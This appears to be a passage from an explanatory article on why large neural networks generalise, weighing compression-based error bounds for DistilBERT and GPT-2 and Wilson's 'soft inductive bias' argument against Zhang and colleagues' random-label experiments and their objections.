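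DistilBERT and GPT-2 labelled reviews as positive or negative, and the loss used for them had a maximum of 0.18. The bound on the loss was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, compared with measured losses of 0.012 and 0.010. Only DistilBERT's bound is below 0.08, the loss of a model that always gives both answers a probability of one half. The corresponding bounds on the error rate were below 50% for both models.

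### Does generalisation need rethinking?

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their random-label experiments that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". They maintained this position in 2021, when they republished the work with "still" in the title. They also proposed a test by which a measure cannot explain generalisation if it has the same value for true and random labels.

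Wilson replies that compressed size is such a measure and passes the test. He also argues that the behaviour is not unique to neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit noise exactly, but it also fits simple data well if training penalises the higher powers more heavily. Gaussian processes, a much older method, reproduce the results of the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels. In both cases the class is very flexible, but the method favours simple functions when they fit the data. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on the class.

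The two sides disagree less about class-wide measures than their titles suggest. Wilson agrees that the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain the results. He makes a partial exception for the fat-shattering dimension, but this depends on networks fitting noise only with small margins. That condition fails in the linear example, because the learned classifiers fit arbitrary patterns at a distance of 32, almost as large as the training margin. It is more plausible for image classifiers, since Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky found much smaller normalised margins with random labels than with true ones.

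The strongest objection to Wilson's account is that it does not explain why training on photographs or text produces a compressible network. The bound proves only that a network which fits its training data and compresses well will generalise. Wilson calls the stronger compression bias of larger models a "fascinating open question", but suggests that simple solutions occupy a growing share of the space of weights as networks get larger. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted the data, and found that it generalised about as well as a trained network. If that is the reason, the architecture and the data explain generalisation, and file size only measures their effect.

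A small file can also leave out most of what the network has learned. For CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained their surrogate on half of the training set, then trained a small add-on using the remaining data and compressed only the add-on. It was about 30 bytes, and they note that it improved the network only marginally, if at all. The bound is valid because they evaluated it on data that the first stage did not use. But nearly all the learning took place in the first stage, whose complexity the 30 bytes do not measure.

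A network's compressed file can be large even when the function it computes is simple. Replacing the last few digits of every weight with random ones makes the file harder to compress but hardly changes the network's predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds partly avoid this problem by averaging over many similar networks, and Li and Xu avoid it by giving weight to all functions close to the trained one, not just the trained one.
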